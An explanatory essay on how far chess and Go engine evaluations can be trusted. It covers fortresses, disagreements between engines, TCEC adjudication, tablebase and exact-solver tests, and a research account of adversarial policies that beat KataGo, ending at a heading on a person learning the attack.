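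Another check is whether an engine evaluates equivalent positions consistently. Swapping the colours and turning the board round, for example, should only change the evaluation's sign. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of such changes. The first tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions at depth 10 and found discrepancies for every kind of change. The second reproduced these discrepancies but found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper, and reported that for each position the differences disappeared beyond some depth. A discrepancy shows that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the engine may make the same mistake in both positions.

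Players can also play the engine's main line forward a few moves and run the search again. The new search starts closer to the critical position and reaches further beyond it. It also examines the position on the board fully, even if the earlier search had treated the moves leading there as unpromising. In Plaskett's puzzle, this works only if someone suspects the right move. At depth 30, the winning knight check was not among Stockfish's five best moves, so following any of those five lines would have led away from the solution. Once the researchers had played the check, Stockfish needed to search about 500 million positions to find the mate, instead of 1.9 billion.

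If an engine had to search a billion positions before a sacrifice suddenly reversed its verdict, its quick evaluations of other positions with the same pieces and an exposed king also deserve less trust. So do its scores for the other moves in the original position. Stockfish's score of −3.16 for the second-best move at depth 39 came from the same kind of search that had missed the win at depth 30.

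An evaluation can stay steady as the search deepens and still be wrong. The engine always has to evaluate the positions where the search stops, and searching deeper will not remove an error that appears in all of them. In *Chess Pure Strategies Are Probably Chaotic*, Chaves called this the receding horizon and argued that no practical evaluation of typical chess positions could be satisfactory, but the argument rests on an unproven conjecture that chess is mathematically chaotic. Blocked positions are the best-known source of these persistent errors.

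Selective search can also produce a steady but wrong evaluation when the solution is short. *Stockfish TI is coming*, another forum thread, discusses an endgame in which White has a mate in five. White puts a bishop beside a black rook, which cannot capture it without exposing the black king to White's other bishop. The white king then advances, shielded by the first bishop, and the other bishop takes the rook with checkmate. One engine still showed 0.00 at depth 85, after nearly 12 minutes and 3.5 billion positions.

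## Comparing engines: fortresses and other disagreements

If an engine misjudges every position at the end of its search, running it longer won't reveal the error. A different engine might reveal it, as long as it doesn't misjudge the same positions. The best-known disagreements involve fortresses, positions in which one side has much more material but cannot win.

### Why more search does not reveal a fortress

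In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested chess engines on a set of positions that includes a very simple fortress. White has a king, a bishop and three pawns against a king and three pawns. Black's pawns on e5, f6 and g7 stand directly in front of White's pawns on e4, f5 and g6, so no pawn can move. All the black pawns are on dark squares, and White's bishop can only reach light squares, so it can never attack them. White's king can't take them either, because other pawns protect two of them and Black's king guards the third. Black draws by moving the king back and forth.

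Anyone who notices the colours of the squares can see this without calculating. Another version of the test gives White nine bishops on light squares, and the position is still a draw.

An engine's evaluation normally counts extra bishops as an advantage, and in a fortress, searching deeper does not correct this. The search in Klein's bishop sacrifice reached positions that were much easier to judge than the one on the board, but in a fortress the later positions are nearly the same as the first. White still has the extra bishops after thirty moves, so every line ends with a high evaluation.

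Only the drawing rules can lower the evaluation. White can delay a draw by repetition by moving the bishops to new squares. One bishop has 29 squares available, and nine bishops can be arranged on those squares in about ten million ways, so useless extra pieces make the draw harder for a search to find. The fifty-move rule takes 100 half-moves to apply. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress that Stockfish rated as clearly winning until someone played enough moves for the search to reach the fifty-move draw.

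A comment on the post explains why the developers have not fixed this. Every change to Stockfish has to pass the self-play tests described earlier, and fortresses are so rare that code for detecting them has not strengthened the engine enough to justify the added complexity. Joseph Ellis added such code to Crystal, his modified version of Stockfish.

### Disagreements between Leela and Stockfish

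In one game of a Chess.com engine championship, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that Stockfish evaluated a position from this game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which for Stockfish means an almost certain win, for more than 100 moves.

Monroe and Chalmers had trained the network that Leela was using. They also had a larger network of their own evaluate the position without any search. It assigned the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent, and estimated Leela's chances as 2 per cent for a win, 76 per cent for a draw and 22 per cent for a loss. This estimate was much closer to the truth than Stockfish's, though it still overstated Stockfish's chances of winning.

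In another game, Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn and went on to win. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation did not turn against White until several moves later. The researchers' larger network ranked the pawn advance first and gave Black a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 54 per cent chance of drawing.

To test whether this evaluation depended on the trapped rook, the researchers removed a white pawn needed for the trap. This left Black a pawn better off, but the network's expected score for Black fell from 67 to 56 per cent, and its probability for the pawn advance from 37 to 5 per cent. Players can use this method when two engines disagree. If removing a piece brings their evaluations closer together, that piece is probably part of the reason they disagree.

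Monroe and Chalmers chose these two games to illustrate the strengths of their own networks, so the games don't show that Leela recognises fortresses in general. The forum post claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on positions like its example. Zahavy and colleagues cite a study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which even the best of several Leela networks failed to solve some fortresses after a million simulations. Those networks were older, and testers often compose fortresses that look very different from normal game positions.

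When the two engines disagree about a sharp position, Stockfish is right more often than Leela. My TCEC Experience (2021), a blog about the Top Chess Engine Championship, describes a game in which Stockfish's evaluation of its own position started above +1 and began to climb after move 10. Leela's evaluation hardly changed until move 14, when it jumped past 2 in Stockfish's favour. Plaskett's puzzle, which Stockfish solved and Leela did not, is a more extreme case. Zahavy and colleagues found the same pattern in 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts. Stockfish 15 solved 88 per cent of them, and AlphaZero, whose design Leela copies, solved 66 per cent.

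The engine that wins a match can still misjudge a position in it. Stockfish beat Antifish, a version of Leela trained to defeat it. But *Stockfish Wins Computer Chess Championship Bullet; 'Escalation' Next* describes a game between them in which Stockfish's evaluation put it clearly ahead from move 15 to move 21, until the supposed advantage disappeared.

Engines can also agree on which side is better but differ on how risky the position is, as Stockfish and Leela did in game 53 of the 17th championship final.

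### Penrose's positions and a group of AlphaZero players

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess position that people can understand but that is difficult for engines, hoping to learn what is distinctive about human thinking. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, and White has only a king and four pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and all three bishops are on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Every other move loses, even the two that capture a rook.

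Zahavy and colleagues built a test set of 53 positions from this one, a similar position by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. An engine had to judge whether each was a win, a draw or a loss. The researchers also used an online version of Stockfish, not running at full strength, to help them comment on individual positions. Stockfish recognised the draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. It was also right when they replaced the second bishop with three pawns, but wrong when they added a fourth. They suspected that the engine went wrong once the material advantage passed some threshold.

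In one variation, White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a pawn advance. Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for Black until White had made the advance.

A version of AlphaZero with reduced training made a different mistake in Penrose's original position, which is a draw. It evaluated the position as a win for White before searching and as a loss after searching.

The researchers then trained a group of ten AlphaZero players to play differently from each other. All ten shared one network, which received a label identifying the player to imitate. Nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces on different squares from the most similar player in the group. The bonus fell to zero once the two were different enough, so that players would not give up too much strength to be unusual. The tenth, the main player, was rewarded only for results. In total, the group trained on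 as many games as a single AlphaZero.

The table shows the percentage of positions each engine or player solved. Stockfish had 20 minutes per move, and AlphaZero and each player in the group had 100 million simulations, which took about as long.

| Test set | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero | Main player | Player chosen by rule | Any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose positions and fortresses (53) | 57 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
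| Multi-move challenges (15) | 51 | 30 | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Enthusiasts' hard puzzles (200) | 88 | 66 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
| Lichess puzzles (560) | 99.9 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 99 |

AlphaZero judged 24 of the 53 Penrose positions correctly, while at least one player in the group was right about 29. The last column counts a position as solved if any of the ten players solved it, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which player to believe. The researchers therefore also tried a rule that used only the players' own searches. The rule chose the player with the lowest evaluation among those close to the highest, to avoid overestimates.

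The rule raised the score on the enthusiasts' puzzles from 68 to 78 per cent but did not improve it on the Penrose positions. The results probably differ because a player that has found a forced win gives a higher evaluation than the players that missed it. In a fortress, when the side with extra material is to move, the highest evaluations come from the players that missed the draw.

A group of ten players could solve more positions simply because it gets ten attempts. To test whether this explained the improvement on the Lichess puzzles, the researchers gave one player several attempts, with different random choices in the search. The varied group still solved more. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the Penrose set, so some of the five extra positions solved there may be due to luck.

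Fortresses are hard to find by search, but more time sometimes helps. Stockfish 15 judged 42 per cent of the Penrose set correctly with two minutes per move and 57 per cent with twenty. Crystal, with its fortress code, scored 54 and 58 per cent at the same time limits, so the code helped much more when time was short.

### Training an engine on the position it misjudges

When engines fail because they have never met anything like a position, training on that position can help. Zahavy and colleagues started half of AlphaZero's self-play games from their puzzles, without giving it the solutions. It then judged 51 of the 53 Penrose positions correctly. (For AlphaZero without this training, the paper reports both 4 and 41 per cent in short searches and does not explain the difference.)

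The improvement was mostly limited to arrangements of pieces similar to those used in training, and AlphaZero learned very little about fortresses in general. When the researchers held back 17 positions at random and trained on the other 36, AlphaZero judged 15 of the 17 correctly, because the training set included close variations of them. When they instead held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, it judged only two of the 17 correctly.

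Go engines failed in a similar way on Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection by the leading Japanese player Inoue Dosetsu Inseki. The problem, first published in 1713, may be the hardest ever composed for Go. It involves evenly balanced races between huge groups, and a small early choice can matter 100 moves later. Players had studied it for years and written whole books about it without reaching a certain solution.

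Jane Street, the trading firm whose blog published David Wu's work on KataGo, reports that as far as its researchers knew, every earlier engine, including the June 2019 version of KataGo, had failed almost completely at the problem. Human analysis showed that the engines were wrong. Comparing them with one another would not have exposed their errors, because they had all been trained mainly on ordinary games, where such shapes hardly ever occur, and they all missed key moves.

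Wu then trained KataGo for a week on the problem. About 70 per cent of the self-play games started from the problem's opening position or from later positions in known lines, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve the engine's general strength. Wu did not tell KataGo which moves people considered best. In each game, he set White's compensation so that KataGo's estimate of the result was roughly even. A point or two could then decide the game, so winning depended on getting the exact score right.

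KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, including one especially strange move that it began to prefer only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in human analysis of some side variations and suggested three new moves in the main line. In the best line previously known, Black won by 3 points. With the new moves, KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2.

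The new solution is also uncertain. Early human analysis seemed to support the moves, but KataGo was still overconfident or underconfident in some lines and sometimes needed tens of thousands of simulations to find the right move. The training was a single informal run, and a one-point difference between Japanese rules and those KataGo used makes the score less certain. Still, players could now check specific moves that neither they nor the earlier engines had considered.

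### Ending games when engines agree

Players can use disagreements between engines to decide which positions to study. A position that one engine evaluates as won and another as drawn is worth searching longer or playing out along its main lines.

Tournament organisers use agreement between engines to end games early. Under the rules that TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, published for around its 14th season, a game was drawn from move 35 onwards if both engines' evaluations had stayed within 0.08 pawns of zero for five moves. A capture or pawn move restarted the count. A side won if both engines evaluated it as at least 10 pawns ahead for five moves. The organisers dropped the rule for wins in the 20th season, at the end of 2020, but kept the one for draws.

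The limit for draws has varied. chess24 describes an earlier version of the rule that applied after move 40 and required evaluations within 0.05. By early 2021 the limit was 0.15, according to rules quoted in the forum thread *So I got a bit of a free time and browsed latest*. A limit in pawns also changes meaning when developers rescale an engine's evaluations, as Stockfish's developers did in 2022 and 2026.

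A large share of results depend on this rule. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (My TCEC Experience, 2023) reports that half of the games in that final were drawn and that the rule ended 45 per cent of all the games, so the engines' agreement decided about nine in ten of the draws. My TCEC Experience (2025) describes a game in which Leela had won a pawn. Stockfish's evaluation fell first, but the game continued until Leela's had fallen far enough too.

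A forum poster complained that the organisers had stopped unclear games as draws because Stockfish showed 0.00, even though neural engines often win such positions. The complaint is partly unfair, because the rule requires both engines to agree. But two engines can give the same evaluation in pawns and still disagree about risk, because an evaluation near zero can mean either a dead draw or good winning chances for both sides.

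Stopping the game also removes the evidence that would show whether the engines were right, since the tournament simply records the draw they both predicted. The organisers could test such predictions by letting a random sample of these games continue and counting how many produced a winner. *Computer Chess Championship Stockfish Leads After Stage 1* reports that Chess.com's championship added a draw rule to spare viewers the most tedious games. A small error rate may be acceptable for that purpose, but a player who wants to know whether a particular position is drawn needs stronger evidence.

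### Whether the engines make the same mistakes

How much agreement is worth depends on how often engines make the same mistakes. Suppose that two engines each misjudge 10 per cent of positions, calling a win a draw or a draw a win. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 per cent of positions and both are wrong in 1 per cent. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2 per cent

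Now suppose that whenever one engine is wrong, the other is wrong half the time. Both are then wrong in 5 per cent of positions and right in 85 per cent, so the chance of error when they agree rises to

0.05 / (0.85 + 0.05) ≈ 5.6 per cent

The second engine reduces the chance of error only from 10 to 5.6 per cent. Agreement can be misleading in positions that both engines usually misjudge. If each misjudges 80 per cent of one kind of fortress, they are wrong in about 94 per cent of the cases where they agree, even if their errors are independent.

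Engines do make such mistakes together. My TCEC Experience (2020) describes a game between Xiphos and rofChade, two engines that search in much the same way as Stockfish. For a while, both gave Xiphos an advantage of more than 3 pawns. The game was drawn after reaching an ending in which each side had one bishop, on squares of opposite colours. Such endings are known to be hard to win even with extra pawns.

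Leela and Stockfish used to be more independent than they are now. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 14 was the first official release with such a network, which was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. When version 17 came out, Stockfish's developers called Leela's data essential. For version 18, they could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, according to the release announcement. By version 19, a Leela network had rescored all the training positions.

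If Leela consistently overrates some kind of position, Stockfish's network is therefore likely to learn the same error. When the two engines give similar evaluations of a quiet position, the second evaluation may add little evidence. This applies to the opening positions in Park's study, nearly all of which Leela also rated as roughly equal. Both engines may well be right about them, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been before 2021.

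Stockfish and Leela are still partly independent, because Stockfish's much smaller network can't reproduce all of Leela's evaluations and the two engines search differently. They disagreed strongly in both of the games that Monroe and Chalmers describe, which were played after Stockfish had started training on Leela's data. Their agreement is more convincing on a long forced line, because Leela's search doesn't use the shortcuts that can make Stockfish's search miss a reply.

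The strongest alternative to Stockfish may not give the best second opinion. Stockfish beat Reckless in the final of the championship's 29th season, for which Leela did not qualify, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless searches in the same basic way as Stockfish, so those two are more likely to miss the same moves than Stockfish and Leela are. The online database ChessDB is even less independent, because Stockfish produced the analysis of its more than 45 billion positions.

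To keep neural engines distinct, the championship's old rules required each entrant to be unique in at least two of three parts: the code that trained the network, the network itself and the program that runs it. The rules did not list the training data, so two engines could count as different even if they had learned from the same positions and evaluations. To find out how many errors such engines share, a tester would need positions whose true value is known.

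## Checking engines against solved positions

When the result of a position under perfect play is known, a tester can count an engine's errors without relying on another engine's evaluation. Complete tables of these results exist for chess positions with few pieces. In Go, an exact program can solve certain endgames, and researchers have solved some very small boards.

### How tablebases work

A program that builds a chess tablebase lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards from them, marking each position in which one side can force a win. When it can mark nothing more, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first.

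The first free set of tables for seven pieces, counting both kings, took five months to compute. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. In one of these positions, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. The fifty-move rule, which the tables take into account, would make this a draw in a real game.

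There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven. Ronald de Man, who wrote the program that built the seven-piece tables, has now written one for eight. In the 2026 forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he says he does not expect the full set before the end of 2030.

Some eight-piece tables are already available. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture occurs, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. This removes most of the computation. Such positions make up only 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach.

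The new tables confirm that only one bishop move would have drawn the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts had needed about thirty years to show this convincingly. The tables also show that Tigran Petrosian missed a win when he drew with Viktor Korchnoi in 1976, though Lichess notes that the win is tricky even with an engine's help.

### Leela and Stockfish against the tablebases

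Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested a 2021 version of Leela on three- and four-piece endings. They used every position in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a mistake only when Leela's move did change it, so a slow win counted the same as a quick one. Haque (2021), in a thesis of the same title on the same project, added a random sample of positions from a difficult five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. The table shows the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake.

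| Search | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.23 | 1.86 |
| 400 simulations | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.086 |
| 800 simulations | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.052 |
| 1,600 simulations | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.028 |

A small search removed nearly all the mistakes. In the four-piece endings, the network alone made 47,581 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, and a search of 400 simulations cut this to 714. More than half of those came from endings where each side had one pawn, and none came from rook against rook. In queen against rook, all the remaining mistakes were in positions where the forced mate was many moves away.

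The four-piece and five-piece columns are not quite comparable, so the increase between them may not be as steep as it looks. The four-piece figure is an average over six endings, some of them easy, whereas Haque chose the five-piece ending partly because its wins can take up to 131 half-moves.

One position with a pawn on each side shows how the search can go wrong. White wins by racing the pawn forward. Both pawns become queens, and White then gives three checks, the last of which wins the black queen standing behind its king. This takes 15 half-moves, and Leela's network rates most positions along the way as close to a draw. The network ranked the winning pawn move first, but the search favored a king move that only draws. The search settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations, once it had reached the end of the winning line.

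In a position from the five-piece ending, the network again chose a winning move without search. After 36 simulations, the search switched to a drawing move, and it did not return to a winning one until about 80,000 simulations. The network's initial ranking of moves counts for less as the search grows, so a consistent error in later evaluations can override a correct first choice.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines without search. Stockfish made a mistake in 1.5 per cent of won positions and 1.7 per cent of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.3 and 1.1 per cent. These are averages, and the rates differ widely between endings.

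| Ending | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook, won | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Rook against pawn, won | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, drawn | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Queen and rook against pawn, won | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Stockfish did better in most of the five-piece endings. In queen and rook against pawn, however, 87 per cent of its mistakes came when White was attacking the pawn, and a human player would usually just capture it.

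These results are weak evidence of how Stockfish performs in normal use. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below their full strength, and Stockfish depends on search much more than Leela does. In four of the endings, both engines improved greatly when allowed to search 400 positions, and Leela still made fewer mistakes. But Stockfish would search 400 positions in about a third of a millisecond at the speed it reached on Plaskett's puzzle. The researchers also don't report how often both engines went wrong in the same position, which would have shown how independent their errors are.

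Errors of this kind have little effect on the results of matches between engines. A forum member quoted by Raphexon (2021), in *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?*, expected Stockfish to gain less than 10 Elo points from having the six-piece tablebases. This is an informal estimate, but on the assumptions used earlier for Stockfish's own testing, confirming even a 10-point gain would take about 5,000 games. With a tablebase, each wrong move can be identified as soon as the engine makes it.

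### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no equivalent of these tables because players keep adding stones, so the position doesn't shrink towards a small set of endings. Late in a game, however, stones that can no longer be captured may divide the board into regions that don't affect each other. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a program that solves such endgames exactly, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

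The program first finds the safe stones and territory, then searches each remaining region separately. It calculates how much each move improves the position, which mathematicians call the move's incentive. A move is optimal if its incentive is at least as great as every other move's. When two incentives can't be ranked without knowing what else is on the board, the program runs a full search, but only of the moves that could still be best.

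Splitting the board into regions greatly reduces the program's work. Suppose there are ten regions, each with a single sequence of four moves. Players could interleave these sequences in about 10³⁴ ways, but the program only has to examine and compare the ten sequences.

The mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe developed this theory for Go and composed 22 endgames to illustrate it. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) reports that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from a prepared endgame, then swapped sides and won again.

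In all 22 problems White is to move and can win by half a point, often with only one or two correct first moves. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58 per cent of them without search and 74 per cent with 100 simulations. The researchers also adapted nine of the problems for the solver and tested 126 positions that arise from them when both sides play perfectly. These positions are easier because less remains to be decided and several moves often win. KataGo chose correctly in 94 per cent of them without search and 98 per cent with it.

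KataGo then played White against the solver from 120 of the easier positions and won 109 times, or 90.8 per cent. The solver won all 120 when it had White. The published paper gives KataGo's search as 500 simulations per move, while Husna's thesis gives 100. KataGo's win rate is lower than 98 per cent because winning a game usually takes several correct moves in a row. A player who is right 98.3 per cent of the time would make six correct moves in a row in about 90 per cent of games. Since all 120 positions come from nine problems, some of the 11 losses may come from the same weakness.

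Some of the losses came in simple endgames with long corridors, which are narrow lanes of empty points that one player pushes into and the other closes off. The moves in different corridors have similar but unequal values, and KataGo had not learned to rank them. It often captured stones when another move was worth slightly more.

A longer search did not reliably help. As the researchers raised the limit from 100 simulations to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 simulations. It put White's chance of winning below 40 per cent for every move, although White had a forced win. In another, it found a winning move at 1,600 simulations but later went back to a losing one. It gave both moves high win rates, which did not reliably distinguish the winning move from the losing one.

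The results show that KataGo can misjudge a position that is almost finished, and that searching a thousand times longer may not correct the mistake. They don't show how often KataGo misplays ordinary endgames, because these endgames were composed to depend on tiny differences in value.

### Wrong moves that do not change the winner

An exact solver can also find moves that lose points without losing the game. An engine that has learned only to maximise its chance of winning, as AlphaGo did, tends to play such moves. Suppose White is 6.5 points ahead with one fight still unsettled. One move gains two points and wins 98 per cent of the time, while another gives up a point to end the fight and wins 99 per cent of the time. The engine plays the second move, which is a three-point mistake when counted in points.

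The engine may also give up points for no benefit. When every reasonable move almost always wins, the estimated winning chances are nearly equal, so small errors in the estimates decide which move the engine plays. The same happens when every move loses.

KataGo takes some account of the score, but Husna and Müller found signs of the same tendency. In 345 of the easiest positions, KataGo with 100 simulations always secured the best result, but it chose a move with the highest incentive only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that its search favours any win and gives less weight to small differences between moves, though they say they did not test this closely enough to be sure. In another game, KataGo played Black from a lost position, and its first move led to a loss by 1½ points instead of half a point.

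An engine's error rate depends on what the tester counts as an error. Haque and colleagues counted only moves that changed the result. Counting every lost point will turn up more mistakes by the same engine.

### Very small boards and a fully solved game

Researchers have solved Go on five-by-five and six-by-six boards, according to Haque, Husna and colleagues in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. The seven-by-seven board shows how hard it is to be certain without a full proof. For decades, most analysts agreed that Black would win by 9 points with perfect play under Japanese rules. In 2020, analysis with KataGo revealed a cut for White that earlier solutions had missed, which changed the likely margin to 8 points.

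KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes how the project then built a large database of the best lines. Expanding it corrected several errors KataGo made when analysing positions directly, but the project warns that the result is still not rigorously proved. A tester who graded engines by the old consensus would have marked the better move as wrong.

The best evidence on whether skill in endings carries over to earlier play comes from awari, an African game in which two players compete to capture 48 stones from twelve pits. Romein and Bal (2002) worked backwards through all 889 billion positions in 51 hours on a computer with 144 processors, and showed in *Awari is Solved* that the game is a draw with perfect play.

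They then checked the eight games that the two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played against each other in a 2000 tournament. Marvin had chosen a correct move 82 per cent of the time and Softwari 87 per cent, although observers had expected almost perfect play. Marvin won the last game despite making 13 wrong moves.

Romein and Bal counted any move that gave up a stone as an error, so some of the errors only changed the margin. In the second game, Marvin was already losing when four wrong moves increased its deficit from one stone to twelve. Other errors changed the result, and in three of the games both programs had a winning position at some point. On average, each program lost about a quarter of a stone per move.

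Both programs had complete tables for positions with 34 or fewer stones, and the organisers stopped each game when it reached such a position, so all of these mistakes came before the programs could play perfectly. Some were in the programs' opening books, the lists of prepared moves, as early as the third move. Experts had misjudged the openings too, believing that only one reply to a common first move avoided defeat, when two others also draw.

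### How far a good score carries over

Stockfish and KataGo are far more sophisticated than those awari programs, so the percentages don't apply to them. But awari shows that a program can play the ending perfectly and still make frequent mistakes before it. No one had learned from the programs' developers or matches how frequent those mistakes were.

The chess error rates can't be reliably extrapolated to a full board either. With 400 simulations, Leela's rate was 25 times as high in the five-piece sample as in the four-piece endings. If it kept growing by that factor with each added piece, it would pass 100 per cent at eight pieces. The rate must therefore level off somewhere, but the solved positions don't show where.

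The averages also give every legal position the same weight, however unlikely it is to occur in a game. In the eight-piece tables, 1.3 per cent of the legal positions account for half of those that players reach. An engine could therefore play better in practice than its score suggests if most of its mistakes are in positions that never arise, or worse if they are mostly in common ones.

Solved positions also leave out much of what makes a middlegame hard to judge. With four pieces on the board, a player doesn't have to decide whether an attack is worth sacrificing a knight for, or whether a blocked position can be opened. Even the simple fortress with one bishop and six locked pawns has nine pieces, counting the kings, which is too many for the complete tables.

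When an engine's evaluation contradicts a tablebase, the engine is wrong, however highly rated it is. If it misjudges a type of rook ending, its evaluation of any middlegame likely to lead there is also doubtful. Chess players can reduce this problem by connecting the engine to the tablebases, so that it uses the exact result whenever its search reaches a solved position. The engine still has to estimate the value of every other position in the search.

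## Trying to exploit the engine: the attacks on KataGo

Researchers can look for an engine's errors by training an opponent to exploit them. This does not require solved positions, because the rules of Go decide who wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs can beat it.

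### How the attacker learned

The researchers call their program an adversarial policy, a player trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. It started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. Because that copy never learned, the attacker could keep practising whatever worked, whereas in self-play a trick soon stops working because the engine learns to answer it.

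An engine's search normally assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the engine does. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find plans that a sensible player would refute but KataGo would not. The researchers let the attacker query KataGo's network about any position but not inspect the network's internal settings.

A random player has little to learn from a strong engine because it loses every game. The researchers therefore began with an early version of KataGo, whose whole training history is public, and moved to later versions as the attacker improved. They then gradually increased KataGo's search.

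The first attacker exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and human players then remove any stones that are obviously dead. KataGo had trained under computer rules that count every stone left on the board as alive. The attacker scattered hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as though they were dead, and the attacker passed too. Because the stray stones counted as alive, KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train KataGo.

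A Go player could dismiss this as a technicality. The researchers fixed it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers trained a second attacker against the corrected KataGo, using 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It found an error in how KataGo judges groups of stones.

### A ring of stones

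A surrounded group is safe if it has two eyes, separate enclosed spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Otherwise it has to capture one of the groups around it before its own liberties run out.

In the attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a closed ring of its own. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The ring does not have two eyes, and its liberties are running out. KataGo could often save it with one simple move, but it judges the ring to be safe and plays elsewhere. Eventually the attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring.

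Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur (6 dan), analysed one such game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo estimated its winning chance at above 90 per cent by move 9, and Pelrine agrees it was well ahead. At move 20 the attacker began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. At move 74 it started using those stones to encircle a ring of KataGo's stones, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo did not play them and lost by 83.5 points.

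In another game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung repeatedly in the 25 moves before the attacker captured its ring. The estimate was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250, above 99 per cent at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266, 99 per cent at move 268, and below 1 per cent at move 272, one move before the capture. The two sides were fighting a ko, a position in which they could take turns capturing a single stone, but each had to play elsewhere before recapturing.

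Swings this large would warn anyone reviewing the game, but they often come late. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of a game it is going to lose, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. If a 99 per cent estimate were calibrated, the engine would lose one such game in a hundred, but it lost nearly all of them against this attacker.

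David Wu, KataGo's author, suspects that the network miscounts liberties. It may have learned a method that works on chains of stones with loose ends but counts the same liberties again when the chain forms a closed ring. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one contributor points out that KataGo judges similar positions correctly when the surrounding stones don't form an unbroken ring, which fits Wu's explanation but doesn't prove it. The contributor also expects KataGo to overrate the safety of a ring whichever side owns it.

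### More search helped only partly

The table gives the second attacker's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing fix. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

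With the passing fix, KataGo did slightly better at 4,096 visits, but the attacker still won 95.7 per cent of games. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at that number of visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The last two percentages are each uncertain by more than 10 points because they come from only 50 games. The difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is too large to be chance. Searching longer helps KataGo, though not reliably. The project's website lists positions from five games in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

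A longer search helps if it reaches the capture of the ring. Until then, the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe in each new position, much as Stockfish keeps counting useless bishops in a fortress. The attacker did no better with more than 600 visits per move, so its success did not come from calculating further ahead than KataGo.

These results are a clear example of intransitivity, which makes Elo ratings depend on the choice of opponents. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and an ordinary amateur beats the attacker. KataGo was exploitable even though, in theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and even though some researchers had expected such cycles to become rarer among strong Go players.

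### A person learns the attack

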